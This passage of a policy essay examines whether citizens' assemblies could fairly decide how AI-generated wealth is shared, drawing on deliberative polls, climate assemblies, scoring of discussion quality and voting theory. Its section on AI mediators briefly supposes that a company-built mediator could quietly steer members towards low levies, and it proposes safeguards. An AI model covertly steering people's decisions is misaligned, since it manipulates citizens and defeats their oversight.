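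The Brussels jury's task came closest to a problem of distribution. Its members had to imagine an AI system deciding who got electricity during a shortage, and to say which households should come first. They produced a ranking, along with a list of values and conditions for the system's use. Setting priorities for an AI fund is similar, since both involve giving some people less so that others can have more. Pop Stefanija and Heyman, who helped design the process, criticized it. Many jurors dropped out, the method discouraged jurors from asking whether AI should be used for this purpose at all, and some of the results risked being as generic as the expert-written ethics guidelines that the jury was supposed to improve on.

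### South Korea's reactor decision

Much more money depended on South Korea's deliberative poll of 2017 than on any of those mini-publics. President Moon Jae-in had promised during his campaign to stop building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Gori 5 and 6. By then they were 28.8% complete and had cost $1.4 billion, according to Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation projects. Moon suspended the work, referred the question to the poll and promised to follow its result.

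A government-appointed committee surveyed about 20,000 people by telephone and selected 500 volunteers from among them, balanced by sex, age and opinion of the reactors. Of these, 471 completed the process. Members had a month to study before they met. The committee sent each of them a 70-page sourcebook. The committee wrote the explanation of the procedure and the science, and each side wrote a chapter making its case. In a random half of the copies, the two sides' chapters appeared in reverse order. Members also had 11 online lectures, with a participation rate of 92%, and experts from both sides answered their questions.

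The members then spent three days together. In each of four sessions, both sides gave presentations, members talked for an hour in groups of nine or ten, and each group put one question to each side. The side being questioned had two minutes to answer, its opponents had two minutes to rebut, and the first side then had one minute to respond. Many members complained that an hour was too short for a group of that size, especially because they had to spend much of it agreeing on what to ask.

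In the final survey, 59.5% voted to finish the reactors and 40.5% to cancel them. But 53.2% also wanted South Korea to reduce its use of nuclear power, while 35.5% wanted to keep it the same and 9.7% wanted to expand it, as Aju Daily reported. Moon resumed construction and said there would be no new reactors. The two majorities are compatible. Isozaki (2018), in *Policy Shift of Energy Policy and the ‘Public Opinion’ in South Korea*, suggests that members wanted less nuclear power but chose to finish the reactors because they thought the country could not switch to renewable energy immediately. They rejected Moon's campaign promise to cancel the reactors but supported his long-term aim of reducing nuclear power, which suggests that they were not simply voting for or against him.

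The deliberation changed fewer minds than these results might suggest. *The Effects and Antecedents of Perceived Fairness in the Deliberative Process* (2021) compares members' answers from the beginning and end of the three days.

| Opinion on arrival | Cancel at the end | Resume at the end | Undecided at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel (153 members) | 147 | 3 | 3 |
| Resume (209 members) | 8 | 198 | 3 |
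| Undecided (109 members) | 36 | 64 | 9 |

Only 11 of the 362 members who arrived with an opinion switched sides. Support for resuming among members with an opinion was 58% both on arrival and at the end. The three days mainly helped undecided people decide. The month of study beforehand may have had a larger effect, but this comparison cannot measure it, and the study had no control group.

Kim, Kim and Yim (2020), in *How deliberation changes public opinions on nuclear energy*, found that learning more widened the political divide among members over the reactors. People on the left and right seem to have drawn different lessons from the same material. The same might well happen in an assembly on AI gains. A member who learns how a wealth fund works could come to see it either as a fair return to the public or as a dangerous concentration of state power.

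There is also some evidence that members gave too much weight to what they heard last. Kim and Yim (2018), in *Compensation to Local Residents*, counted the topics that members raised in their written answers to the final survey. The people and businesses near the reactors were the third most common topic, with 189 mentions, although the online lectures had covered them for only about five seconds. Just before the survey, a campaigner against the reactors had given a speech about residents near another plant who were demanding to move away. Kim and Yim conclude that the speech biased the answers. The evidence for this is thin, because 119 of the 189 mentions came in answers about what the government should do if it cancelled the reactors. Local people had expected jobs and money from the project, so members could have thought of compensating them without the speech. Still, organisers could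 easily leave a gap between the last presentation and the vote.

### Values, forecasts and experts who disagree

The record so far suggests that ordinary people can question experts, weigh competing aims and reach a practical compromise. Chen (2021), who analysed thousands of statements from a deliberation in Ghana, also found thoughtful discussion of complex policies. Decisions about values require these skills. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Why deliberative polling?* argued that the reactor decision could not be left to technocrats because it was partly about values, and technocrats have no right simply to apply their own.

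How well members rank their values depends on how organisers ask. The Korean members rated almost everything as very important, with safety at 6.7 out of 7, a stable energy supply at 6.33 and the environment at 6.29. The Brussels jurors had to rank households, which is harder and more useful. An assembly on AI gains should have a fixed sum to divide, so that its members also have to set priorities.

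None of these mini-publics tested whether members could forecast tax revenue, put a price on shares or predict job losses. There is little reason to think they could, since economists themselves disagree on the answers. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu of MIT estimated that AI would raise productivity by no more than about 0.7% over ten years. A year earlier, economists at Goldman Sachs had forecast that it could raise world output by 7% over a similar period. The two figures measure slightly different things and both are now dated, but a tenfold gap between serious forecasts makes a large difference to a fund that depends on AI profits.

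In South Korea, members could not always rely on the basic facts they were given. The Korean Nuclear Society (2017), a professional body that supported the reactors, complained that its side had objected to 19 claims in the opponents' part of the sourcebook and that 12 of them remained without a note. Participedia says that a panel of experts checked the numbers in the book, but not the other arguments. A second statement by the Korean Nuclear Society (2017) criticized one of the opponents' lectures for claiming that South Korea had paid the American company Bechtel 3 trillion won out of its earnings from a reactor deal. The society put the figure at 30 billion won, a hundredth as much. The society was not neutral, but members cannot settle a factual dispute of that size by listening to both sides for an afternoon. They need an independent referee with access to the accounts.

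When no neutral party assesses experts' claims, members may judge experts by how well they speak. The setting of a debate can matter too. *Deliberative Effect and Opinion Changes* found that televised debates on the Shin-Gori reactors helped the case for cancelling them, while debates between experts helped the case for resuming construction.

Organisers can reduce this problem by asking opposing experts to write a joint statement of what they agree on, where they differ and what evidence would change their minds. This would help members separate disputes about facts from disputes about values. Two economists might agree on how much a 50% levy would reduce investment and disagree only about whether the public's gain was worth that loss, which members are as entitled to judge as the economists are.

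When the forecasts differ, members can write a rule that works under any of them. For example, they could have a fund spend the first $200 per person each year on retraining and split anything above that equally between cash and health care.

| Payout per person | Retraining | Cash | Health care |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| $500 | $200 | $150 | $150 |
| $1,000 | $200 | $400 | $400 |

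The lowest payout is about what a voluntary 5% stake might provide, and the highest is close to what Sanders's office promised. Members would only need to decide what mattered most when money was short and how to share it when there was more. They could do this without knowing which payout was more likely, and officials could do the arithmetic each year.

This approach is less useful for deciding how large the levy should be, because its size may affect how much AI companies invest and earn. If experts cannot agree on that effect, members could recommend a low rate with a fixed date for reviewing it. But a low rate would let the companies' owners keep gains that the public might have shared. Members would have to decide whether they would rather risk taking too little or discouraging too much investment.

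## How well assemblies deliberate

Members who understand a levy can still decide badly if two or three confident people do most of the talking, or if everyone is too polite to say who would lose money. Good deliberation requires people to give reasons for what they want, take opposing reasons seriously and be willing to change their minds. This standard owes most to the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that a rule is valid only if everyone it affects can accept its consequences after a free exchange of arguments. Rules for dividing money rarely pass that test, because almost any such rule leaves somebody with less than another rule would.

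### Scoring a discussion

Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues (2003), in *Measuring Political Deliberation*, turned Habermas's ideas into a scoring system, the Discourse Quality Index. They tested it on a House of Commons debate, and other researchers have since applied it to ordinary citizens. Coders read a transcript one speech at a time and score only speeches that contain a demand, meaning a proposal about what the group should or should not decide, so a question about how a wealth fund works gets no score.

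Suppose a member of an assembly on AI gains says: "An equal cheque is a decent idea, and I accept that it would be simpler to run. But people who lose their jobs to AI should get more, because they'll still have rent to pay and won't have wages. We should look after whoever is worst off. Could we pay everyone $600 and put the other $400 into a fund for people who've been laid off?" A coder might score the remark like this:

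| Category | Scale | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | 0–1 | 1 | Nobody interrupted her |
| Level of justification | 0–3 | 2 | She gives one complete argument (no wages, so greater need); a 3 needs two |
| Common good | 0–2 | 0 and 2 | She names a group that would gain (0) and appeals to helping the worst off (2); both codes apply |
| Respect for groups | 0–2 | 1 | She says nothing against laid-off workers, but nothing explicitly positive either |
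| Respect for demands | 0–2 | 2 | She calls the equal cheque a decent idea |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0–3 | 3 | She accepts that an equal cheque would be simpler |
| Constructive politics | 0–2 | 2 | She offers a compromise on the question under discussion |

If she had said only "Everyone should get the same cheque", she would have scored 0 for both justification and constructive politics.

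The index does not measure whether a speaker is right or sincere. Steenbergen and colleagues left sincerity out because coders cannot observe what a person really wants. A member who owns AI shares could therefore score very well by arguing that a low levy serves the public good.

Researchers have also never agreed on how high a score has to be for deliberation to count as good, as Bächtiger and Lindell point out. The index can show that one table had a better discussion than another, but not that either discussion was good enough to justify giving the group control of $350 billion a year. *Deliberation and polarization* (2023), a review of 80 studies, found that few of them assessed the quality of the discussion, even among those on mini-publics.

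### What taking part does to members

Researchers have paid more attention to how members change. People Powered's *Impacts of Citizens' Assemblies*, published in early 2026, condenses 66 studies from 24 countries into 19 findings. It concludes that assemblies "reliably" increase members' knowledge, skills and political efficacy (their sense that they can understand and influence politics), and that they can help people with extreme views find common ground. People Powered promotes participatory democracy and wrote the review partly for campaigners. Each finding rests on at least three studies, a weak standard because three positive results would mean little if ten other studies had found no effect.

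A meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many studies, is less open to this problem. Theuwis, van Ham and Jacobs analysed 100 quantitative studies from 1980 to 2020, covering mini-publics, referendums and other forms of participation. They found that mini-publics change members' policy opinions and improve their political attitudes, knowledge, reasoning skills and confidence in their own political ability. However, a quantitative study can lack a control group.

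Lisbon's citizens' assembly allowed a stricter test because researchers could use its lottery as a natural experiment. *The Effects of Participating in Government-Led Citizens' Assemblies* found that two full days of deliberation increased members' knowledge of the issue and their belief that government responds to people like them, and this held in two editions of the assembly. But members did not become more confident in their own political ability, unlike in the meta-analysis, and they did not get better at recognising how hard collective decisions are. That last result is worrying for an assembly on AI gains, whose members would have to accept that any choice disappoints someone. Two days may have been too short to produce these improvements.

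The controlled evidence is fairly strong for knowledge and mixed for confidence. Claims that members felt heard, enjoyed the experience or found the process fair rest on members' own reports. In *Why isn't everyone doing this?*, Pope describes a 2026 webinar where one speaker warned that organisers often report such results about their own assemblies and seldom follow members for long. In *Small-Scale Deliberation and Mass Democracy*, van der Does and Jacquet reviewed 60 studies of longer-term effects on members and of effects on outsiders, and judged the evidence for most of these effects tentative.

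It is also unclear how much the most alienated members change. *Deliberative mini publics as learning schools for democracy* (2024) studied dissatisfied and radical members of a Polish assembly and got inconclusive results, possibly because recruitment favours people who already follow politics and so have less to learn.

### America in One Room

The best-known controlled study of deliberation on economic policy is America in One Room, a deliberative poll held in Dallas in September 2019. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) report in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* that 526 registered voters came from around the country for a long weekend and all but three finished. A control group of 844 stayed at home and answered essentially the same questions at about the same times. The participants discussed 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment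 and foreign policy. They alternated between 90-minute sessions in groups of about 13 and sessions questioning experts.

Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarised, with many Democrats at one end of a 0-to-10 scale and many Republicans at the other. After the weekend, the two parties' average positions were closer on 22 of the 26. The control group barely changed. Seven of the 26 proposals concerned the economy and taxes, and these are the average scores, where 0 means "strongly oppose" and 10 means "strongly favor":

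| Proposal | Democrats, before and after | Republicans, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Government bond for every newborn, usable at 18 | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 |
| $15 federal minimum wage | 8.31 → 6.34 | 3.26 → 2.57 |
| Free public college for those who can't afford it | 7.58 → 6.47 | 2.59 → 2.65 |
| Yearly wealth tax on the richest | 8.16 → 7.33 | 3.83 → 3.91 |
| Tax capital gains like wages | 6.35 → 6.49 | 4.61 → 4.58 |
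| Repeal the estate tax | 3.33 → 3.27 | 5.66 → 5.42 |
| Cut corporate tax from 21% to 15% | 2.50 → 1.57 | 5.77 → 3.45 |

Support for the bond for newborns fell from 62% to 21% among Democrats and from 15% to 5% among Republicans. This is directly relevant to AI gains because the Treasury secretary's idea of putting AI companies' shares into Trump Accounts would also give children money to use as adults. The agenda also included a monthly cash payment to all adults, the closest proposal to an AI dividend, but it is not among the 26 proposals for which Fishkin and colleagues report scores by party. The bond is therefore the nearest guide, and its result suggests that a popular giveaway can lose most of its support once people discuss the price.

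Democrats did raise concerns about cost and the national debt. Worry about the debt would also explain why both parties turned against a corporate tax cut, which Republicans had favoured when they arrived. It does not explain why Democrats became less supportive of a wealth tax, which would raise money. An AI wealth fund might do better than the bond, because donated or confiscated shares would not add to the debt directly. But members would have to hear about its less obvious drawbacks, such as lower investment or the need to sell shares to pay for the cheques.

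The parties often moved closer together without both moving towards the middle. On the bond, the gap between them shrank from 4.14 points to 2.16 because support fell more among Democrats than among Republicans. Still, feelings towards opponents improved a lot. On a 100-point scale, Democrats' rating of Republicans rose by 13.1 points while the control group's fell by 0.7, an effect of 13.8 points. The effect on Republicans' ratings of Democrats was 14.9 points.

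On all 26 proposals, the participants with the most extreme positions moved closer together than their counterparts in the control group, who stayed at home, did. Some moderation is automatic because people who start at 0 or 10 can only move inwards, but this applies equally to both groups. It is harder to rule out that people who accept a trip to Dallas to talk politics are unusually open to persuasion.

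Fishkin and colleagues say that some of the changes also faded, although differences in voting intention were still dramatic more than a year later. PolicyEd, a site with teaching material on the experiment, says more bluntly that people "ultimately went back to their old views". An assembly votes at the end of its last weekend, when the effect of deliberation is probably strongest. If a vote will determine payments for decades, organisers should ask members again six months later and publish both results.

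### Who does the talking

In a 90-minute session with 13 people, dividing the time equally would give each person about seven minutes to speak. If two of them speak for 20 minutes each, the other 11 get an average of about four and a half minutes. Unequal speaking time matters more for AI gains than for most subjects, because the people with the most to gain or lose from a dividend may be the least used to speaking in meetings.

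In 2012 the political scientists Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker reported an experiment in which 94 groups of five people chose a rule for redistributing income. They found a large gender gap in how much people spoke. Under majority rule, women spoke less than their share unless they clearly outnumbered the men. When the group had to decide unanimously, the gap disappeared even with few women present. Women may therefore not be heard equally in an assembly that is half female and decides by majority vote. Requiring unanimity is not a practical remedy for an assembly of 100, since it would give every member a veto.

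Evidence on class is similar. Marlène Gerber and colleagues used an updated Discourse Quality Index to score EuroPolis, a deliberative poll with participants from across the European Union. In 2018 they reported that working-class members were less likely to contribute to high-quality deliberation. Some participants scored highly on every measure, so ordinary people can meet the ideal, but the ability was unequally spread.

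Part of the class gap may come from the index, which gives a speaker only 1 out of 3 for justification if she supports her conclusion with just an illustration. A call-centre worker who describes how she lost her job to a chatbot, and then her flat, would get a 1, while an economist with two arguments about labour markets would get a 3, even though the worker has arguably told the group more that it did not know. In *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) summarise a chapter by Sharoff, which argues more generally that deliberation tends to favour people who already know the right vocabulary and forms of argument.

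Mixed groups bring together people who would otherwise never talk. Larry Diamond, one of the organisers of America in One Room, told Stanford News (2021) that conservative professionals talked with homeless people, low-income participants talked with corporate executives, and attitudes shifted as people learned how a policy would affect others. But this is an organiser's impression, and it does not show how long each person spoke. According to the Deliberative Democracy Institute Wiki's *Bachtiger* entry, the updated index measures equality by counting each participant's words. Any assembly that records its discussions could easily publish those counts by gender, education and income, and facilitators could check them after the first day and call on the quieter members.

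### Do groups go to extremes?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that discussion tends to push groups towards a more extreme version of what most members already thought. He calls this the law of group polarisation and gives two reasons for it. The first is that the majority brings more arguments. If seven people at a table of ten favour taking half of the AI companies' shares, and everyone contributes one new argument, the table hears seven arguments for the plan and three against. The second is that people compare themselves with the group and adjust their views to fit in.

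The research on this looks evenly divided at first. Of the 80 studies in *Deliberation and polarization*, 31 found that discussion reduced polarisation and 29 found that it increased it. The results look less confusing once the studies are sorted by how the researchers set up the discussion:

| Type of discussion | Polarisation rose | Polarisation fell |
|---|---|---|
| With a facilitator (46 studies) | 24% | 52% |
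| Without a facilitator (25 studies) | 56% | 16% |
| Mixed groups (42 studies) | 26% | 55% |
| Like-minded groups (11 studies) | 64% | 27% |

Citizens' assemblies have facilitators and mixed groups, so they belong in the favourable rows. But the comparison is not an experiment. Political scientists, many of whom expect deliberation to reduce polarisation, ran most of the studies that resemble assemblies. Social psychologists tended to study short tasks in small groups and more often found that discussion increased polarisation. Facilitators might also reveal what the researchers hope to see. Nearly nine in ten studies measured the effect immediately after the discussion.

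The group polarization Sunstein describes is probably real, and assemblies can probably contain it, but only if somebody makes the minority's arguments. America in One Room used balanced briefing papers to do this. It also held no show of hands, so nobody had to reveal a final position to the group. Members of an assembly have to write recommendations together, which gives them more reason to conform, even if the final vote is secret. An assembly may also include few opponents of redistribution. A written case from each side, like the chapters in South Korea's reactor sourcebook, would supply some of the missing arguments.

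Good design does not guarantee moderation either. The Korean poll had all of these features, and learning still widened the gap between left and right. Moderation is also not always an improvement, because the midpoint between a good plan and a bad one may be a poor plan.

### Agreement without a decision

A group can also reach agreement by leaving out whatever its members disagree about. Almost anyone could support the statement "AI wealth should help workers and families", because it requires no one to give anything up. But suppose a fund has $350 billion to pay out and members want to spend $100 billion of it on retraining. The annual cheque then falls from $1,023 to about $730. An assembly that recommends retraining without mentioning the smaller cheque leaves that conflict for somebody else to settle.

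The Discourse Quality Index is poor at detecting when a group glosses over a conflict, because it rewards respect and compromise, and such a group may show plenty of both. It also gives a 0 for the content of an argument whenever a speaker mentions the interests of a particular group. Steenbergen and colleagues would allow self-interest, but they expect speakers to show that it is compatible with the common good. When one person's gain is another's loss, members need to hear plainly who would lose and how much, and a pensioner who says "I'd rather have the cash" gives them useful information.

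There is little direct evidence on how often assemblies avoid such conflicts. The Swiss assembly appears to have done so when it proposed new spending without estimating the cost.

However, three days of polite discussion did not force South Korea's participants to agree, and they were still split over the reactors at the end. In 2026, a civic assembly in Lexington, Kentucky, took up a small question of money and recommended raising city council members' part-time pay to the full-time average wage. Shelly Kuhl, a member, argued strongly against the raise and lost, but she remained enthusiastic about assemblies. Pope quotes her as saying "I got the big thumbs down, but that's ok." Her case shows that open disagreement and goodwill can coexist, although she was not giving up any of her own income.

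These cases suggest that the form of the question matters more than how politely members behave. In both South Korea and Lexington, members faced a definite choice that some of them were bound to lose. An assembly on AI gains could do the same by having members vote on complete budgets for the payout. It should also publish the size of the minority and its reasons, so a government can tell consensus from a narrow win.

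### AI mediators

Software can now do some of a facilitator's work. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind published an experiment with a system named the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher. In small groups in the UK, each member privately wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several statements that might express the group's common ground. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system picked the one with the best combined ranking. Members then wrote criticisms, and the system revised the statement in response.

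The research involved 5,734 people. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups tended to be less divided afterwards. The human mediators were fellow participants chosen by the researchers, so the result does not show that the machine would outperform a professional. The machine does address the problem of unequal speaking time, because it reads every opinion, including those of quiet participants. The researchers also found that its successful statements included minority views as well as the majority's.

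Later work has tried AI with larger groups and studied public attitudes to it. In early 2025 the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky, collected ideas online from nearly 8,000 residents and used AI to sort them and find points of agreement. Anyone could take part, so the consultation lacked the protection against organised lobbying that a lottery provides. The same year, the political scientists Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch reported a survey experiment with 1,850 people in Germany. Respondents who read about deliberation run by AI were less willing to take part, and expected lower quality, than those who read about deliberation run by humans. An AI mediator might therefore make discussion fairer but reduce the number of volunteers, when assemblies already struggle to recruit.

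A more modest use of AI is to help members put their own case. In the handbook edited by Pournaras and colleagues, Sharoff suggests that AI could translate official language into plain words and help people turn everyday experience into arguments, but warns that it may introduce errors or bias. The call-centre worker could use such a tool to explain what her story implies for the design of a fund, though she would need to check that the argument still reflected her views.

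Using an AI mediator to decide how AI gains are distributed raises two further problems. First, a system that searches for the statement with the widest support will tend to find vague statements, because nobody loses anything by agreeing to them. Organisers could reduce this by having the system draft complete budgets. Second, there is a conflict of interest, because Google built the Habermas Machine and would be among the companies paying a levy. A mediator that slightly favoured low levies could steer the result without any member noticing. An assembly that wants AI help should run a model with downloadable weights on its own computers, publish the instructions it gives the model, and let members reject any draft in favour of their own words.

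## Who sets the question and how that can steer the answer

Whoever writes an assembly's question, lists the options, picks the evidence or decides the order of votes has power over the outcome. Political scientists call this agenda-setting. It can determine the answer even when the lottery is fair, the members are well taught and the discussion is good. It doesn't require bribing or lobbying members, and the people who do it may only be trying to fit a large subject into a few weekends.

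Organisers can steer an assembly through its remit, the options it considers, its witnesses, its facilitators, how its proposals are drafted and how it votes. Most of the evidence comes from two climate assemblies, because researchers observed both from the inside. Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues (2022), in *"Co-construction" in deliberative democracy*, report what 30 social scientists saw at the French Citizens' Convention for Climate. Elstub, Carrick and colleagues (2021), in *The Scope of Climate Assemblies*, observed Climate Assembly UK and surveyed and interviewed its members.

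### The remit and the options

Climate Assembly UK could debate only how to reach net zero by 2050, and critics thought this made the exercise a sham. The Institute of Economic Affairs' *Citizens assemblies and mandate manufacturing* argued that the main parties had agreed on the target without giving voters a choice, and that a "glorified focus group" of 108 people could not supply the missing mandate.

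The defence is that an elected parliament had already chosen the target. Elstub and colleagues think the commissioning body should set the broad remit, because an assembly that reopens a settled question will probably get no response. The limits were also looser than the critics implied. Members could add recommendations, and Climate Assembly UK reports that two proposals for a date earlier than 2050 failed because slightly more members opposed them than supported them.

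The critics are right, though, that the assembly's report is not evidence that the British public wants net zero, because nobody asked the members whether they wanted it. Similarly, an assembly asked only how to spend the returns on a 5% stake in AI companies cannot show that the public is satisfied with 5%.

The topics that organisers leave out can matter as much as the headline question, though they get less attention. The parliamentary committees told the British organisers to drop freight, green investment, direct industrial emissions and the emissions from imported goods if time ran short. In France, the governance committee, which ran the convention, divided the work into housing, work, transport, food and consumption. All five are about how people use energy, and the convention hardly discussed how France should produce it or whether it should use nuclear power. An assembly on AI gains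 with one group on cash, one on services and one on retraining would never discuss how much to take from the companies.

Once the remit is set, someone has to draw up the options. In the British assembly's third weekend, the academics in charge of its content presented "future scenarios" for members to vote on. For shopping, one scenario was based on efficiency, one on repairing and sharing, and one on using less. Some members wondered where the scenarios had come from. One told the researchers about sitting out the first vote: "I refused to participate because I didn't own them." After the first weekend, 77% of members felt that they had influenced its decisions very much or quite a lot, compared with 29% after the third. The scenarios may not be the only reason, because the organisers had also just split the members into three groups.

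### Witnesses, facilitators and drafters

The French governance committee invited speakers mostly at its own discretion and did not always explain its criteria. It did not consistently separate academics from campaigners, and it ignored several requests from members for particular witnesses. When experts disagreed, they spoke in turn and could not challenge each other's evidence. The people who chose the speakers had a lot of influence, because 92% of the 65 members who answered a survey in the last session named outside experts among the most important sources of their opinions.

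The British organisers had more checks. A panel of 12 academics advised on the content, and a politically balanced panel of 19 people from business, charities and the public sector commented on the choice of speakers. spiked's opinion piece *How the Climate Assembly manufactured consent* (2021) still complained that the speakers never disagreed with one another. They did advocate rival policies, but they all took the target for granted. The article also describes a speaker who claimed to represent the UK's young people and generations not yet born, but had no answer when a member asked what percentage of young people agreed with her.

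That exchange partly weakens the article's argument, because the member spotted a weak claim without help from an opposing witness. But members can only do this when a claim sounds odd. If a witness says a 3% levy would cut investment by a fifth, nobody at the table will know whether the true figure is a fiftieth.

Facilitators can influence an assembly too, even if they never give an opinion. In France they consistently avoided conflict and preferred seeking consensus to holding votes along the way, so members did not learn the size of a minority until the end. Giraudet and colleagues also saw experts push certain measures and dismiss others, and facilitators only sometimes stopped them. Of 63 members surveyed, 21 said facilitators had been directly involved in forming the group's aims, and 27 said outside experts had proposed measures the members had not thought of. Giraudet and colleagues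 describe the experts' role in proposing new measures as limited, although more than two-fifths of the surveyed members reported it.

Drafting gave experts another way to influence the proposals. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass on the convention's proposals "without filter" if they were ready to become law. Between sessions, facilitators therefore compiled the members' ideas, technical advisers assessed them and six legal experts rewrote them. Members got the new text at the next session and could change it again. The proposals closely followed the experts' views on buildings and European farm policy, but members went well beyond what most experts had suggested on speed limits.

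Small changes in wording can be worth a lot of money. Suppose members agree on a 3% levy on AI companies' revenue, and a drafter who wants to protect new firms changes "revenue" to "profit". A company with $20 billion in revenue and no profit would owe nothing instead of $600 million. Members who were tired of reading legal text could easily miss the change.

### The vote

The French organisers grouped the convention's proposals into 44 blocks of one to 13 measures, and members had to accept or reject each block whole. They learned this only a few hours before voting began, and many objected. All but one block passed, nearly all with at least 85% support. Each member had helped write only about a fifth of the measures.

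Giraudet and colleagues think that voting on proposals in blocks raised the approval rates. Suppose 60 members out of 100 want an AI dividend and only 30 want a tax break for data centres. If members vote on each separately, the dividend passes and the tax break fails. If organisers put both in one block, and the 60 care more about the dividend than about the tax break, both pass.

Despite all this, Giraudet and colleagues conclude that the members remained free and were fully responsible for their proposals. They point out that members refused to send most of their measures to a referendum, although several organisers had encouraged it. However, one of the 30 researchers, Jean-Michel Fourniau, sat on the governance committee. In a separate account of that work, he argued that permanent assemblies will have to confront the questions of power that running them raises.

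Their other main example of independence is more worrying. In the first session, 72 of the 136 members who answered a survey supported raising the carbon tax. In the second, while economists were debating the tax, a few members angrily interrupted and said they were not there to make up for the government's failures. The convention never took up the subject again, and by the end 57% supported a five-year moratorium on discussing any increase. Control of the agenda had passed from the organisers to a handful of members, not to the whole assembly. A few members could keep an AI levy off an assembly's agenda in the same way.

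### Why dividing money is easy to steer

When an assembly divides a fixed sum, whoever orders the votes can sometimes choose the winner without misleading anybody. Suppose that a third of the members are laid-off workers, a third are pensioners and a third are students, and they have $100 billion to share. Each member prefers whichever plan gives their own group more. There are three plans, with the workers' share first, then the pensioners', then the students':

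- (50, 50, 0)
- (60, 0, 40)
- (0, 40, 60)

The second plan beats the first, because workers get 60 instead of 50 and students get 40 instead of nothing. The third beats the second with the votes of pensioners and students. But the first beats the third with the votes of workers and pensioners, so the majority's preferences go round in a circle. If members compare two plans and then put the winner against the remaining one, the order decides the result:

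| First vote | Plan held back for the second vote | Winner if members vote for what they prefer | Winner if members think ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| (50, 50, 0) against (60, 0, 40) | (0, 40, 60) | (0, 40, 60) | (50, 50, 0) |
| (60, 0, 40) against (0, 40, 60) | (50, 50, 0) | (50, 50, 0) | (60, 0, 40) |
| (0, 40, 60) against (50, 50, 0) | (60, 0, 40) | (60, 0, 40) | (0, 40, 60) |

When members vote for the plan they prefer, the one that the organiser held back for the second vote always wins. The order of the votes still determines the winner when members think ahead, but the winner is a different plan. In the first row, workers can see that (60, 0, 40) would lose the second vote and leave them with nothing, so they vote for (50, 50, 0) from the start.

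Any division among three groups can lose a majority vote to one that takes everything from one group and shares it between the other two. Even an equal split loses to (50, 50, 0). The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979) that when a choice has several dimensions, a chain of majority votes can usually lead from almost any option to almost any other.

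The chain can even end at an option that is worse for everyone than some alternative, as McKelvey noted. For example, (50, 50, 0) loses to (60, 0, 40), which loses to (80, 20, 0), which loses to (30, 30, 30). A majority approves each step, but the final option leaves $10 billion undistributed.

This would be harder in a real assembly, because the organiser would have to know what members want, control every vote and rely on members never considering later votes. Feld, Grofman and Miller, in *Limits on Agenda Control*, show that it is much easier to move a group towards the centre of its members' views than away from it, so plausible sequences of votes will probably end near the middle. Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2003), in *The Banks Set and the Uncovered Set in Budget Allocation Problems*, also find that majority voting on a budget can be much more predictable than McKelvey's theorem suggests.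 Assembly members may also care about fairness as well as their own group.

Still, an organiser can change the result unintentionally, because somebody has to choose the order of the votes. Asking members to rank all the plans on one ballot would remove that choice. In this example it would produce a three-way tie, since each plan is ranked first by one group, second by another and last by the third. A tie is awkward, but it would at least show the public that no plan had a majority.

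### Take it or leave it

An organiser who puts only one proposal to a vote can have just as much power. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) analyses local referendums in which officials propose a budget and voters can only accept or reject it. If voters reject it, spending goes to a fallback level set by law. Romer and Rosenthal assume officials want the largest budget they can get, perhaps because they sincerely believe in their schools.

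Suppose that an assembly's median member (half the members want a lower levy and half want a higher one) wants to take 10% of AI companies' profits, and that the levy will be zero if the assembly says no. If this member dislikes a levy that is too high as much as one that is too low by the same amount, then 20% is exactly as bad as nothing, and anything below 20% is better. Everyone who wants more than 10% agrees, so any proposal below 20% passes. More generally, with a median of m and a fallback of q below it, the limit is 2m − q:

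| Levy if the assembly says no | Highest levy that can pass |
|---|---|
| 0% | just under 20% |
| 5% | just under 15% |
| 8% | just under 12% |
| 10% | nothing above 10% |

An organiser who prefers a low levy has the same advantage. If the fallback is zero, a 1% levy would also pass, because the median member prefers 1% to nothing. The same assembly could therefore approve 1% or 19%, and either way the organiser could truthfully say that a majority of randomly chosen citizens voted for it. This is a reason to be careful with any assembly that only votes yes or no on OpenAI's offer of a 5% stake.

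A change in Oregon law allowed a test of the model. Before 1987, if voters rejected a school district's budget, the fallback was often zero or very low. From 1987 to 1990, it was at least the previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter* that this "safety net" sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with a low fallback.

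### Whether deliberation makes preferences more orderly

Many supporters of deliberation think that discussion prevents voting cycles. A cycle cannot happen if members' preferences are single-peaked, which means that the options fit on a line and each member has a favourite and likes the other options less the further they are from it. Levies of 0%, 10% and 50% would probably fit this pattern, since someone who wants 50% is likely to prefer 10% to nothing, and someone who wants nothing is likely to prefer 10% to 50%. The median member's favourite then beats every other option, whatever the order of the votes.

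*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) tested the idea on 13 issues from nine deliberative polls by measuring the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted a single line, before and after deliberation. The share rose by ten percentage points on average, so participants agreed more about what the disagreement was, although they did not generally agree more about which option was best.

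The largest increase in the proportion of orderly rankings, from 52% to 80%, came when 132 people in New Haven, Connecticut, considered whether neighbouring towns should share their property tax revenue. But the options had an obvious order, from full local control through voluntary agreements and state incentives to compulsory sharing, and participants did not have to decide how much each town would get.

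The argument fails when the question is purely how to divide money. Members' rankings of three options can all fit on a line only if there is an option that nobody ranks last, which goes in the middle. In the example with workers, pensioners and students, each plan is some group's last choice. At most two-thirds of the members' rankings can fit on any line, which is the lowest possible score for three options. Learning more will not help, because a student who fully understands the plan (50, 50, 0) will still see that students get nothing.

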